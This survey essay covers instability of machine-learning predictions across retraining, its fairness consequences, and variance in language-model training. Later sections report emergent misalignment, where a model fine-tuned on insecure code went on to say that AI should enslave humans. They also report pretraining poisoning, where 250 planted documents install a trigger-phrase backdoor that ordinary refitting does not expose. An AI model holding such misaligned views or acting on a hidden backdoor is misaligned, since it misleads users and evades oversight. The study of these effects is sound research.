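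A search can also miss conflicts if it keeps the training data fixed. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compares several ways of training 253 models to predict whether people have a job. Training them all on the same 7,000 records revealed less ambiguity than any of the tested ways of varying the data. For models that output a risk rather than a class, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts a conflict when the estimate changes by at least a chosen amount.

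Underspecification is a broader idea than predictive multiplicity. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The differences may not appear until conditions change. The wheat grower's refits agreed on every field with equal amounts of the two fertilisers, so data from those fields would show almost no predictive multiplicity. The procedure was still underspecified, because the refits gave opposite forecasts for a field with nitrogen alone.

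Churn is the share of predictions that change between two particular models, usually the version in service and its replacement. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) applies the word to two training runs and describes it as the region between their decision boundaries. Some churn is desirable. If a new version cuts the error rate on a yes-or-no decision from 10 to 8 percent, at least 2 percent of the decisions must change. But as many as 18 percent would change if the new version corrected every old mistake and all its own mistakes were new.

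### A clinical study with 100 refits of each model

In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (March 2026), Miller and Blume measured how much refitting a model changes individual patients' risk estimates. They trained each type of model 100 times on sets of 500 cases and 100 times on sets of 5,000, and always tested it on the same 10,000 cases. In one condition, each refit used a different sample of training data, and in the other, only the random seed changed.

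Most of Miller and Blume's detailed figures come from simulated patients, whose true risk is known. Each patient had five measurements, two of them pure noise. The models were a logistic regression with 6 parameters, a logistic regression with added squares and products of the measurements (21 parameters), a neural network with one hidden layer (281), and a larger neural network (33,841). They trained the plain logistic regression in two ways, with a standard solver that always reaches the same answer from the same data and with stochastic gradient descent.

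The models were about equally accurate. Average accuracy ranged from 72.4 to 73.8 percent with different samples of 500 cases, and from 74.0 to 74.1 percent with 5,000 cases. For individual patients, Miller and Blume calculated the width of the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the refits' estimates. They also calculated the flip rate, which is how often two refits put the patient on opposite sides of a 53 percent cut-off. The table gives the width in percentage points, with the flip rate in brackets, for patients with a true risk between 40 and 50 percent.

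| Model | New data, 500 cases | New data, 5,000 cases | New seed only, 500 cases | New seed only, 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard solver | 26.0 (30.4%) | 8.1 (10.4%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Logistic regression, gradient descent | 24.0 (27.5%) | 11.4 (13.0%) | 8.3 (5.9%) | 10.5 (10.1%) |
| Logistic regression with squares and products | 40.7 (39.0%) | 13.0 (16.8%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
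| Network, one hidden layer | 38.9 (36.9%) | 12.8 (14.0%) | 10.7 (7.6%) | 6.9 (5.0%) |
| Network, two hidden layers | 49.1 (39.8%) | 15.4 (15.5%) | 13.7 (6.2%) | 9.3 (6.9%) |

The larger network's estimate for the same patient could range from, say, 20 to 69 percent, depending on which 500 cases it was trained on. For comparison, the lender's standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to a range of about 20 points.

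According to the study's abstract, changing the seed can cause variation "comparable" to that from resampling all the training data. This is too strong for the small training sets, where the networks' seed-only range was just over a quarter of the range from resampling. With 5,000 cases, the seed-only range was between half and two-thirds of the resampling range. More data reduced both kinds of variation in the networks, but reduced the seed-only variation by less.

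The seed also affected the logistic regression trained by gradient descent, even though its loss has a single minimum, probably because training stopped before the parameters reached it. This variation came from the solver. The standard solver removed it, and did so without reducing accuracy when there were at least 5,000 cases.

Models other than neural networks can also be unstable. Logistic regression with squares and products of the inputs has only 21 parameters, but new data changed its estimates about as much as those of the one-layer network. Logistic regression without these terms had an advantage in this test, because Miller and Blume generated the outcomes from a logistic regression.

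With 500 cases, every model had a high flip rate close to the cut-off. The choice of model made more difference a little further away. For patients with a true risk between 30 and 40 percent, two refits of plain logistic regression disagreed 2.6 percent of the time, while two refits of the larger network disagreed 12.7 percent of the time. Below a risk of 10 percent, almost no predictions flipped, whichever model was used, even though the larger network's estimates still ranged over 20 percentage points.

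Miller and Blume then used records from GUSTO-I, a large trial of treatments for heart attacks, to predict death within 30 days. About 7 percent of the patients died, and the cut-off was about the same. The network's estimates again varied more than those of logistic regression, but mostly for high-risk patients. Someone whose estimate moves between 30 and 50 percent stays well above the cut-off, so the recommended treatment doesn't change. A doctor who has to tell the family how likely death is would still want to know about the variation.

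Logistic regression was about 93 percent accurate on these records and the network about 92 percent, but a model that predicted survival for everyone would also be about 93 percent accurate. The networks had no real advantage in accuracy on either task, so the study measures how much stability is lost when a more flexible model brings no benefit. A hospital whose network detects more heart attacks would have to weigh that benefit against less stable predictions.

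### Removing one person from the training data

Five years earlier, Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, had asked how much changes when a single person is missing from the data. They define the leave-one-out unfairness of a prediction for person x as

max over i and k of | P(training on S gives x the class k) − P(training on S₋ᵢ gives x the class k) |,

where the probabilities are over seeds. Unlike hypothesis stability, which is an average, this measure takes the most damaging removal.

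Black and Fredrikson fixed the seed and removed 100 people from the training data one at a time, or 50 for a face-matching task. With neural networks, at least one removal changed the predicted class for about 7 percent of the cases in a German credit dataset, 10 percent in American census records and 77 percent in face matching. The face-matching figure is the least certain, because the selection of face pairs during training still added variation.

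Black and Fredrikson trained a network on census records to predict whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars. It gave a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree a score of 0.87, which meant it predicted that she earned more than that amount. They then removed a 39-year-old service worker who had left school after the 11th grade from the training data. The retrained network predicted that the woman did not earn more than 50,000 dollars. The removal changed 603 predictions, about 2 percent of the dataset.

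On four of the five datasets, the linear models' predictions changed only for people whose scores were within 0.1 of the cut-off. The networks also reversed confident predictions, and on most datasets many of the affected cases had scores above 0.9.

The man's record probably had little to do with the woman's result, since changing the seed reversed about as many predictions as removing a person did. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, also confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in a network's starting weights can produce as much disagreement as a completely new start. Almost any disturbance seems able to change how training turns out. The woman's complaint would then be that her result depended on accidents of training in general.

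Adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately altered inputs, makes predictions more stable when inputs change, but in the experiments it often made them less stable when the training data changed. It roughly doubled leave-one-out unfairness on most of the datasets, and on the census records one version raised the affected share from about 10 to 25 percent. Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over noisy copies of an input, had little effect. A developer who improves input stability should therefore check that predictions haven't become less stable from one refit to the next.

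### From COMPAS to Catalan prisons

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) fitted 100 logistic regressions, each to a bootstrap sample of COMPAS records, and compared their predictions for two people. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split evenly on whether the other would.

Self-consistency is the chance that two refits agree about a person. It is 1 when all refits agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. At 0.7, roughly 82 percent of refits give one answer and 18 percent the other. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half of the people in the COMPAS test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. In census records, most people were above 0.9, though predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

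Searching for the worst case can give a different picture of who is affected than refitting models does. In COMPAS data on violent crime, Marx and colleagues searched for conflicting models and found ambiguity for 72.9 percent of African-Americans and 37.2 percent of white people. Cooper and colleagues refitted models and found almost identical self-consistency across racial groups in COMPAS. Each group's error rate also varied from refit to refit, so an auditor who tests one model may report a gap between groups that another refit would not show. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites later work that traces large variation in measures of group fairness to randomness in training.

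*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), the most detailed follow-up on prisoners, found much more agreement. It looked at possible replacements for RisCanvi, a system that has helped staff in Catalan prisons assess the risk of reoffending since 2009. Singh and Castillo used records of 17,542 releases to build 78 simple scoring models with nearly equal training error, then tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random made the same prediction for 91 percent of the people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent, even though the models gave very different weights to the same facts. If each model were wrong 35 percent of the time, as similar models were in that test, two models could in theory agree as little as 54 percent of the time. They agreed more than that because they mostly made the same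 mistakes, and they disagreed mainly about people close to the cut-off.

Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements helped. Every model had to treat adverse facts as raising risk and progress in rehabilitation as lowering it, and all had similar gaps in error rates between groups. All 78 were trained on the same data, and the experiment with 253 employment models suggests that fresh samples would have produced more disagreement. The 91 percent is therefore probably higher than the agreement between true refits.

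### The case that unstable decisions wrong people

Black and Fredrikson argue that a decision can be unfair, even if it treats no group worse than another, when no consistent and intelligible criteria justify it. Someone who refuses a person a loan or delays their release owes them a reason that concerns their own case. If the same procedure would have given the opposite answer with another random seed or an equally good training sample, a chance event in training settled the matter rather than the facts of the case, and the person has been given no real reason for their loss.

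One of their examples is police use of face recognition searches. American police need probable cause to arrest someone, and a match that depends on whether a stranger's photograph was in the training set is weak evidence. They also cite European rules that entitle people to meaningful information about automated decisions. But they accept that arbitrary predictions may be tolerable when little is at stake.

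Marx and colleagues propose that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. Prisoners usually can't see how their risk score works, let alone find a rival model that would have rated them lower, so Singh and Castillo would give each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces. This follows the legal principle that doubt favours the defendant. Compared with a single scoring model, it cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as risks from 43 to 28 percent, but it also raised the share of reoffenders whom the system missed from 17 to 31 percent, which would put the public at greater risk.

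The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a decision is unjust because it depends on chance. Many people would accept Oregon's Medicaid lottery as a fair way to share out too few places. But Oregon announced the lottery and gave applicants a known chance, whereas a lender that refuses an applicant because of a random seed presents the result as a judgement of that applicant's finances. Stability doesn't make a decision fair either, since a model that always rejects people whose surnames begin with K is stable but still arbitrary.

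The critics' evidence is also narrower than their argument. They refitted models mainly on public benchmark data, and none of these studies followed a deployed system through retraining and counted the people whose outcomes changed. In Catalonia, staff and judges consider the score along with other evidence, so a change in the score need not change the decision.

### Jordan's evidence that variation is unavoidable

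Jordan provides the strongest evidence for a more relaxed view, although the paper is about the quality of models, not the treatment of people. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on a standard set of small photographs, changing only the random seed. The networks averaged 94.42 percent accuracy, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 percentage points.

To test whether some seeds were better than others, Jordan split the test photographs into two halves. The networks that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimates that true accuracy, over all photographs of the same kind, has a standard deviation of 0.03 points between runs. This variation is harmless for a developer who wants the most accurate model, and retraining to find a better seed would gain almost nothing.

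Individual predictions varied far more between runs. The networks classified one photograph correctly in 36 percent of runs and another in 61 percent. Jordan explains the variation by a kind of calibration that earlier researchers had observed in trained networks. Of the photographs that 30 to 40 percent of the networks label as cats, 30 to 40 percent do show cats.

For a yes-or-no question, suppose a share q of the networks answers yes. If calibration holds, the right answer is yes with probability q. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability

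q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

The flip rate, which is the probability that two randomly chosen networks disagree, therefore equals the error rate, even with more than two classes. For Jordan's networks, about 5.6 percent of the photographs get a different label in another run. As long as the calibration holds, the flips can't be eliminated without eliminating the errors.

This makes variation unavoidable for single networks trained this way, but not for prediction in general. A linear model in Jordan's experiments varied by less than 0.01 points between runs, though it still made errors. Averaging many refits also reduces variation. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) proves that bagging can make any regression method with bounded predictions stable across seeds.

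Average accuracy can also vary between runs. In 1,000 separate runs, Jordan further trained BERT-large, an older language model, to recognise paraphrases. Its true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points between runs, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. For image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, the standard deviation rose from 0.034 points to 0.257 when the test images were sketches. Underspecification would lead us to expect this increase on sketches, since models that are equally good on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data.

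Jordan's evidence covers photographs and pairs of sentences, with the training data held fixed. It supports the claim that a new seed rarely changes how well a fully trained network performs. It doesn't address what a developer owes to someone who is refused a loan under one seed but would have got it under another.

### Someone is always near the cut-off

Another defence is that even a perfectly stable model separates nearly identical people at its cut-off, as an age limit of 18 does. The law draws many such lines. Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer include a section titled "Life is Lumpy" in their law-review article on small changes that make a big difference.

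The defence is partly convincing for people who really are close to the line. Among applicants who average 0.52, approval would be right for 52 percent and refusal for the other 48, so neither decision is clearly a mistake. But with a fixed line, the decision at least depends on the applicant's own facts, and someone who is refused can find out what would have to change. When another refit would have reversed the refusal, the applicant's facts did not need to change.

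The number of people near the cut-off also depends on the developer. If people's average scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the flip rate is about 1.13 times the standard deviation of a person's score across refits. A standard deviation of 0.02 gives a flip rate of 2.3 percent, and one of 0.125 gives 14 percent. Miller and Blume found roughly the smaller standard deviation near the cut-off for plain logistic regression with 5,000 cases, and roughly the larger one for the larger network with 500. Some applicants will be near any cut-off, but the share does not have to be as high as one in seven.

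A lender that wants to take more care with borderline applicants also has to identify them. With a linear model, a single score is a fairly good guide, so the lender could send everyone who scores between 0.45 and 0.55 to a human reviewer. Scores from networks like those of Black and Fredrikson are a poor guide, because the woman who scored 0.87 seemed well clear of the borderline, yet removing one other person's record reversed her result. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) advises developers to compare the predictions of equally accurate models before treating them as interchangeable, which a lender with only one trained network cannot do.

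## Large language models and small changes in their training data

Miller and Blume could refit their models 100 times because the largest had only about 34,000 parameters. Language models cost far more to train. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues use the standard estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in one training run,

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads. Their largest models have 1 billion parameters and read 100 billion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens needs 10,000 times as many. Refitting it 100 times would take as much computation as a million of their largest runs.

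Developers train large language models in stages, and the later stages are much cheaper to repeat. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Some developers continue pretraining on a smaller, more specialised collection. Fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of good answers, often only a few thousand. Preference training uses pairs of answers to train the model to produce the kind that people or other models preferred.

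Researchers who want to vary the data can pretrain small models many times, or take one large pretrained model and repeat a later stage of training. The second approach works on models of realistic size, but every repeat starts from the same pretrained model, so researchers can't tell how much the results depend on the pretraining run.

### Repeated pretraining

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a public set of repeated training runs. It extends Pythia, a family of open research models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All 50 runs used the same 300-billion-token collection of English text. The seed changed the starting weights and how the documents were ordered and grouped.

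For each size, average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers were not. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5 on two sets of school science questions. If each question has four equally popular options, two models agree by chance 25 percent of the time, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 percent of questions and the flip rate between seeds is 37.5 percent. Kappa had peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then fell, although most of the gain in accuracy came later.

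Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden spikes in the training loss and unusual accuracy, but none of the 40 runs at smaller sizes were. A developer who trains a model once cannot tell from its final score alone whether the run was typical.

PolyPythias varied only the seed. Some newer studies also draw different training data from the same source, as the two-part definition requires. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained models on three random selections from a collection of educational web pages. With 1.3 billion parameters, average test scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 points across selections and 0.41 across seeds. With 3.3 billion parameters, the figures were 0.45 and 0.09. Both kinds of variation look small, but three runs are too few to say which is larger, because the true standard deviation could plausibly be six times the measured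 one.

*BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) applied a language-model design to written chemical formulas. Each of five runs used a different random 80 percent of 119 million molecules, and performance varied by about 1 percent. That figure excludes a training run that diverged, which is arguably the most important result about stability.

Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, trained a very small model, with 2.4 million trainable parameters, on five random subsets at each of several sizes. They conclude that variability falls rapidly as the subsets grow, but their figures for the loss support only a weaker claim. The standard deviation was 0.07 with 128 training sequences and 0.03 with 65,536, but it fluctuated between 0.02 and 0.10 at the sizes in between.

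### Choosing between collections of text

Magnusson and colleagues tested which of 25 text collections produces the best model. The collections differ in their sources and filtering, so they are not samples from one population. The team trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds.

For some collections, the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds. If two such collections truly differed by one point, a developer who trained one model on each would rank them wrongly about 36 percent of the time. Averaging three runs of each would still give the wrong order 27 percent of the time.

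Developers compare collections of training data by training small models on them and assuming that the ranking will hold for large ones. In the DataDecide results, rankings from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two collections at 1 billion parameters in about 80 percent of comparisons. With 25 collections there are 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) attributes some mistakes of this kind to using identical training settings for every collection. Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made small models' rankings of 23 collections much more reliable. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) re-examined the DataDecide results and found that the share of correct comparisons never guarantees a choice within one point of the best, because a few wrong comparisons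 can involve the collections that matter most.

A method's effect on one ability can also vary between training runs when its effect on the average score is steady. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether models benefit from training on an artificial language before they see ordinary text. Across three seeds, ordinary models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 points, and the extra training added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. But its effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points in the first run to a gain of 0.9 in the last, so a researcher with only one run could have reported that the method harms grammar or that it helps. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which used models with 154 million parameters, even the main benefit was unreliable. Some repeats of an identical setup needed fewer tokens to learn than an ordinary model,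 and others needed more.

### Pretraining differences that appear after fine-tuning

D'Amour and colleagues warned that equally good models can behave differently once conditions change. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this by pretraining 278 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the models could learn the map only from the statements.

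Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, but the test questions mixed the two groups. Although the models' pretraining losses were within 5 percent of one another, their accuracy on the test questions ranged from 7 to 50 percent.

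The usual checks would not have identified the good models. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss were among the 15 best after fine-tuning, about as many as a random choice would give. Accuracy on new questions of the familiar kind didn't help much either, because most models did well on those whether or not they could handle mixed groups.

Repeating only the fine-tuning would also have missed most of the variation. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, and only those near the boundary between good and bad varied much from seed to seed. A hospital or bank that fine-tunes one downloaded pretrained model 14 times could therefore get consistent results and conclude that its procedure is stable, even though another pretraining run would have led to a very different model.

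The cause seems to be the map that each model forms internally. When Yang and Park supplied the true coordinates, average accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17 to 90 percent. They also trained two poor models to imitate the internal activity of a good one, and accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 28 and 27 percent. Imitating the good model's outputs brought no improvement. Two models can therefore give similar answers and still learn very different things from the next dataset, so comparing their predictions before fine-tuning would not have been enough to foresee this difference. The task is artificial, but copying internal activity also improved a fine-tuned Pythia model with 160 million parameters, from 26 to 40 percent on two-step reasoning questions.

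### Repeating the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the same starting model can give very different results from run to run. Researchers have known this since at least 2020, when they saw it in repeated fine-tuning of BERT, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) recounts. It also happens with larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters. Of three runs with different random seeds, two scored about 76 points and the third scored 68.7. That difference was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study.

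The same three models hardly varied in other ways. All reasoned entirely in Greek, at similar length. A developer who checks only the language of the reasoning would think the training was perfectly repeatable. The paper suggests that roughly one run in three fails this way, but one failure in three runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1 to 90 percent.

A comparison between methods can be more stable than the scores. *InstructReplay* (2026) tested three ways of teaching models new facts, running each one three times in each of six settings. One method's overall score had a standard deviation of up to 5.3 points between runs, but the paper's own method still beat the other two in 35 of 36 comparisons. Its side effects were less predictable. On a broad test of knowledge, three runs of one setup lost 4.56, 4.56 and 0.35 points, so a developer who saw only the third would have thought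 the method almost harmless.

Most of these experiments change the seed or the order of the examples. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also changed the sample, by fine-tuning a model repeatedly on different selections from a pool of synthetic documents. The results were similar, but any two selections shared 81 to 84 percent of their documents. The paper therefore treats the spread in its results as a lower bound on the spread that independent samples would produce. The same caution applies to five-fold cross-validation, where any two training sets share 75 percent of their cases.

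In continued training, a document's influence on a language model can also depend on what comes after it. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, inserted five copies of questions from a mathematics test and a programming test near the start of a 25-billion-token training run. Scores on those tests jumped, then gradually fell back as the models trained on clean text. By contrast, the order of the rows in a table has no effect on the coefficients of a linear regression.

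### Emergent misalignment

Training on a small dataset can also change a model's behaviour on subjects far from the dataset's own. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the best-known case in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The answers did not mention the flaws.

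The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as one would expect. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave such answers 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50 percent.

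Models trained on two control datasets did not develop the behaviour. One dataset contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example for a lesson on security. A few words of context in each training request therefore changed how the model later answered questions about marriage or boredom.

Retraining the model on random subsets of the insecure examples would probably not have revealed a problem. Models would learn much the same thing from any subset, so they could all be misaligned and still give similar answers. The change appears only when someone compares models trained on different kinds of examples and tests them on subjects other than programming. Measuring accuracy on the programming task would not help, because the model learned that task well.

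### How well emergent misalignment replicates

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They replaced the original eight questions with 240 unfinished sentences. Betley's team had chosen the eight because the answers were interesting, and Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the misalignment rate was 20 percent on those questions but 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

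The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. For the open models, Schreiber and Goldstein trained one version on insecure code and another on secure code, using two seeds. The table shows how much lower the insecure version scored on alignment, on a scale from 0 to 10. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
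| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only 2 of the 12 models are consistently susceptible. This count depends partly on the precision of the measurements. The base version of DeepSeek doesn't count as consistent because its first result, 1.34, is not significant, even though it is larger than Qwen3-235B's significant result of 1.02. The table is better evidence that the size of the effect varies between seeds than that most models are immune.

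They also found that larger models were more susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility across eight open models and 13 datasets. It used only one training run for each of the 104 combinations, so differences between seeds could have hidden a relationship or, with only eight models, produced a misleading one.

Both teams also looked at when the behaviour appears. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps and looked for the last version without significant misalignment. In five of the seven cases with an effect, that version had already learned at least 90 percent of the programming task, so they recommend stopping training early. Betley and colleagues had followed an open model with 32 billion parameters through training, with five seeds. They doubted that stopping early would work, because performance on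 the task kept improving after misalignment appeared. The models and the lengths of training differed, so both findings may be correct. A test of 720 answers can miss a small amount of misalignment, so a developer who stops early should still test the model on unrelated questions.

Several groups have traced the effect to the form of the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting advice as code and code as advice, without changing the content, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. They could also predict which questions would produce harmful answers by measuring how close each question was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal activity. Closer questions tended to produce more harmful answers, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of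 model and dataset.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the model's misalignment, and further harmful training no longer affected it. They then found that the safe answers were much longer. After they made the lengths similar, harmful training could misalign the model again. A developer who compares two training sets therefore needs to match them on features such as length and format, or the comparison may reflect the effects of those features instead.

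Changing the learning schedule may not be enough to remove emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different schedules for one dataset, and none gave clearly better alignment at the same training loss.

### A nearly constant number of planted documents

Emergent misalignment came from thousands of examples that made up the whole fine-tuning set. An attacker who plants documents on the web can realistically contribute only a tiny share of a model's pretraining data. Until 2025, researchers mostly assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that data, so larger models would be harder to attack because they are trained on more text.

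In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text that were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt.

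A hundred planted documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training tokens. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. When the team repeated the experiment in fine-tuning, the number of planted documents again mattered more than their share of the data.

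Retraining on random subsets of the data is almost useless for detecting the effect of a small set of planted documents. If a developer runs five-fold cross-validation on a collection with 250 planted documents, each of the five models trains on about 200 of them, give or take a dozen, so the models will probably all learn the hidden behaviour or all fail to. The chance that a random 80 percent of the collection contains none of the planted documents is about 1 in 10¹⁷⁵.

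Even if the developer refit the model without any planted documents, comparing it with the models trained on them would not expose those models, because they behave normally when the phrase is absent. The models' answers to ordinary prompts would agree well, and average accuracy would not change. Like the influential rows in the microcredit trials, the planted documents are a small subset with a very large effect, but the effect is limited to prompts that the developer has no reason to try.

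Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or for more complex and harmful behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that 2,500 documents had almost no effect when the target was a more complex behaviour in a model with 4 billion parameters. Later training can also weaken what a model learned earlier, as Souly and colleagues found when they continued pretraining on clean text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), tiny amounts of slanted text shifted the preferences of pretrained models, but less of the shift remained in the larger ones after fine-tuning.

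### Estimating the effect of an example without retraining

Data attribution methods try to predict how a model's output would change if certain training examples were missing. *Under the Influence* (2026) explains that nobody can measure this directly for a large language model because it would require retraining the model once for each example.

Researchers have extended influence functions from regression to neural networks, adding a step that turns the estimated change in the parameters into a change in the output. The calculation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training ended at the bottom. But a neural network's loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum.

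Datamodels avoid the assumption by retraining many times on random subsets. For one chosen output f, such as the loss on a test question, a linear regression then predicts the result from the list of included examples:

f(S) ≈ b + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset S and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the estimated effect of including example i. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits the method to Ilyas and colleagues in 2022.

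The effect of one example is hard to estimate because it is small and the refits differ for many other reasons. Suppose each subset contains a random half of the data, and including one example changes the output by a hundredth of its standard deviation across refits. With m refits, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 2/√m standard deviations. It takes 40,000 refits just to make the standard error as small as the effect. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) says that methods of this kind typically need tens of thousands.

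TRAK, a method from 2023, replaces most of the retraining with an approximation. It treats the trained network as a linear model near its final parameters, so it can describe each example by its gradient, the list of rates at which the output would change with each parameter. Random projections compress these long lists into short ones. TRAK then estimates influence much as in a regression, and averages the results over a few separately trained models to reduce the effect of the seed. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that TRAK's ranking of examples can differ significantly from the true one, but that TRAK can still separate examples with large influence from those with small influence.

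### How well the estimates match real retraining

The standard test of an attribution method starts with many random subsets of the training data. The tester uses the method to predict the loss after training on each subset, retrains the model on each, and calculates the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) contrasts this with retrieval tests, which check whether a method finds the documents known to contain a given fact. A method can pass a retrieval test without predicting how removing those documents would affect the model.

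Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, explain why the seed limits any such prediction. For a dataset S, let f be the output of a newly trained model and f̂ the prediction. The average squared error over seeds is

E(f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − E f)² + Var(f).

The first part shrinks as the method improves. The second part is the variation between seeds, which no method can predict from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom remove this variation by fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples. They ask how the resulting model would have turned out if it had been trained without some of the examples.

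With the seed fixed, MAGIC calculates each example's influence exactly by working backwards through every training step to find how the final output depends on that example's weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation predicts how removing any subset of examples would affect one chosen output. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of 1 percent of the examples used to fine-tune a language model with 2 billion parameters. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of real retraining, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

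Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, confirmed the gap with 400 retrainings of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using 50 test passages.

| Method | How it estimates influence | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works back through every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments and approximates each | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function at the end of training | 0.26 |
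| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

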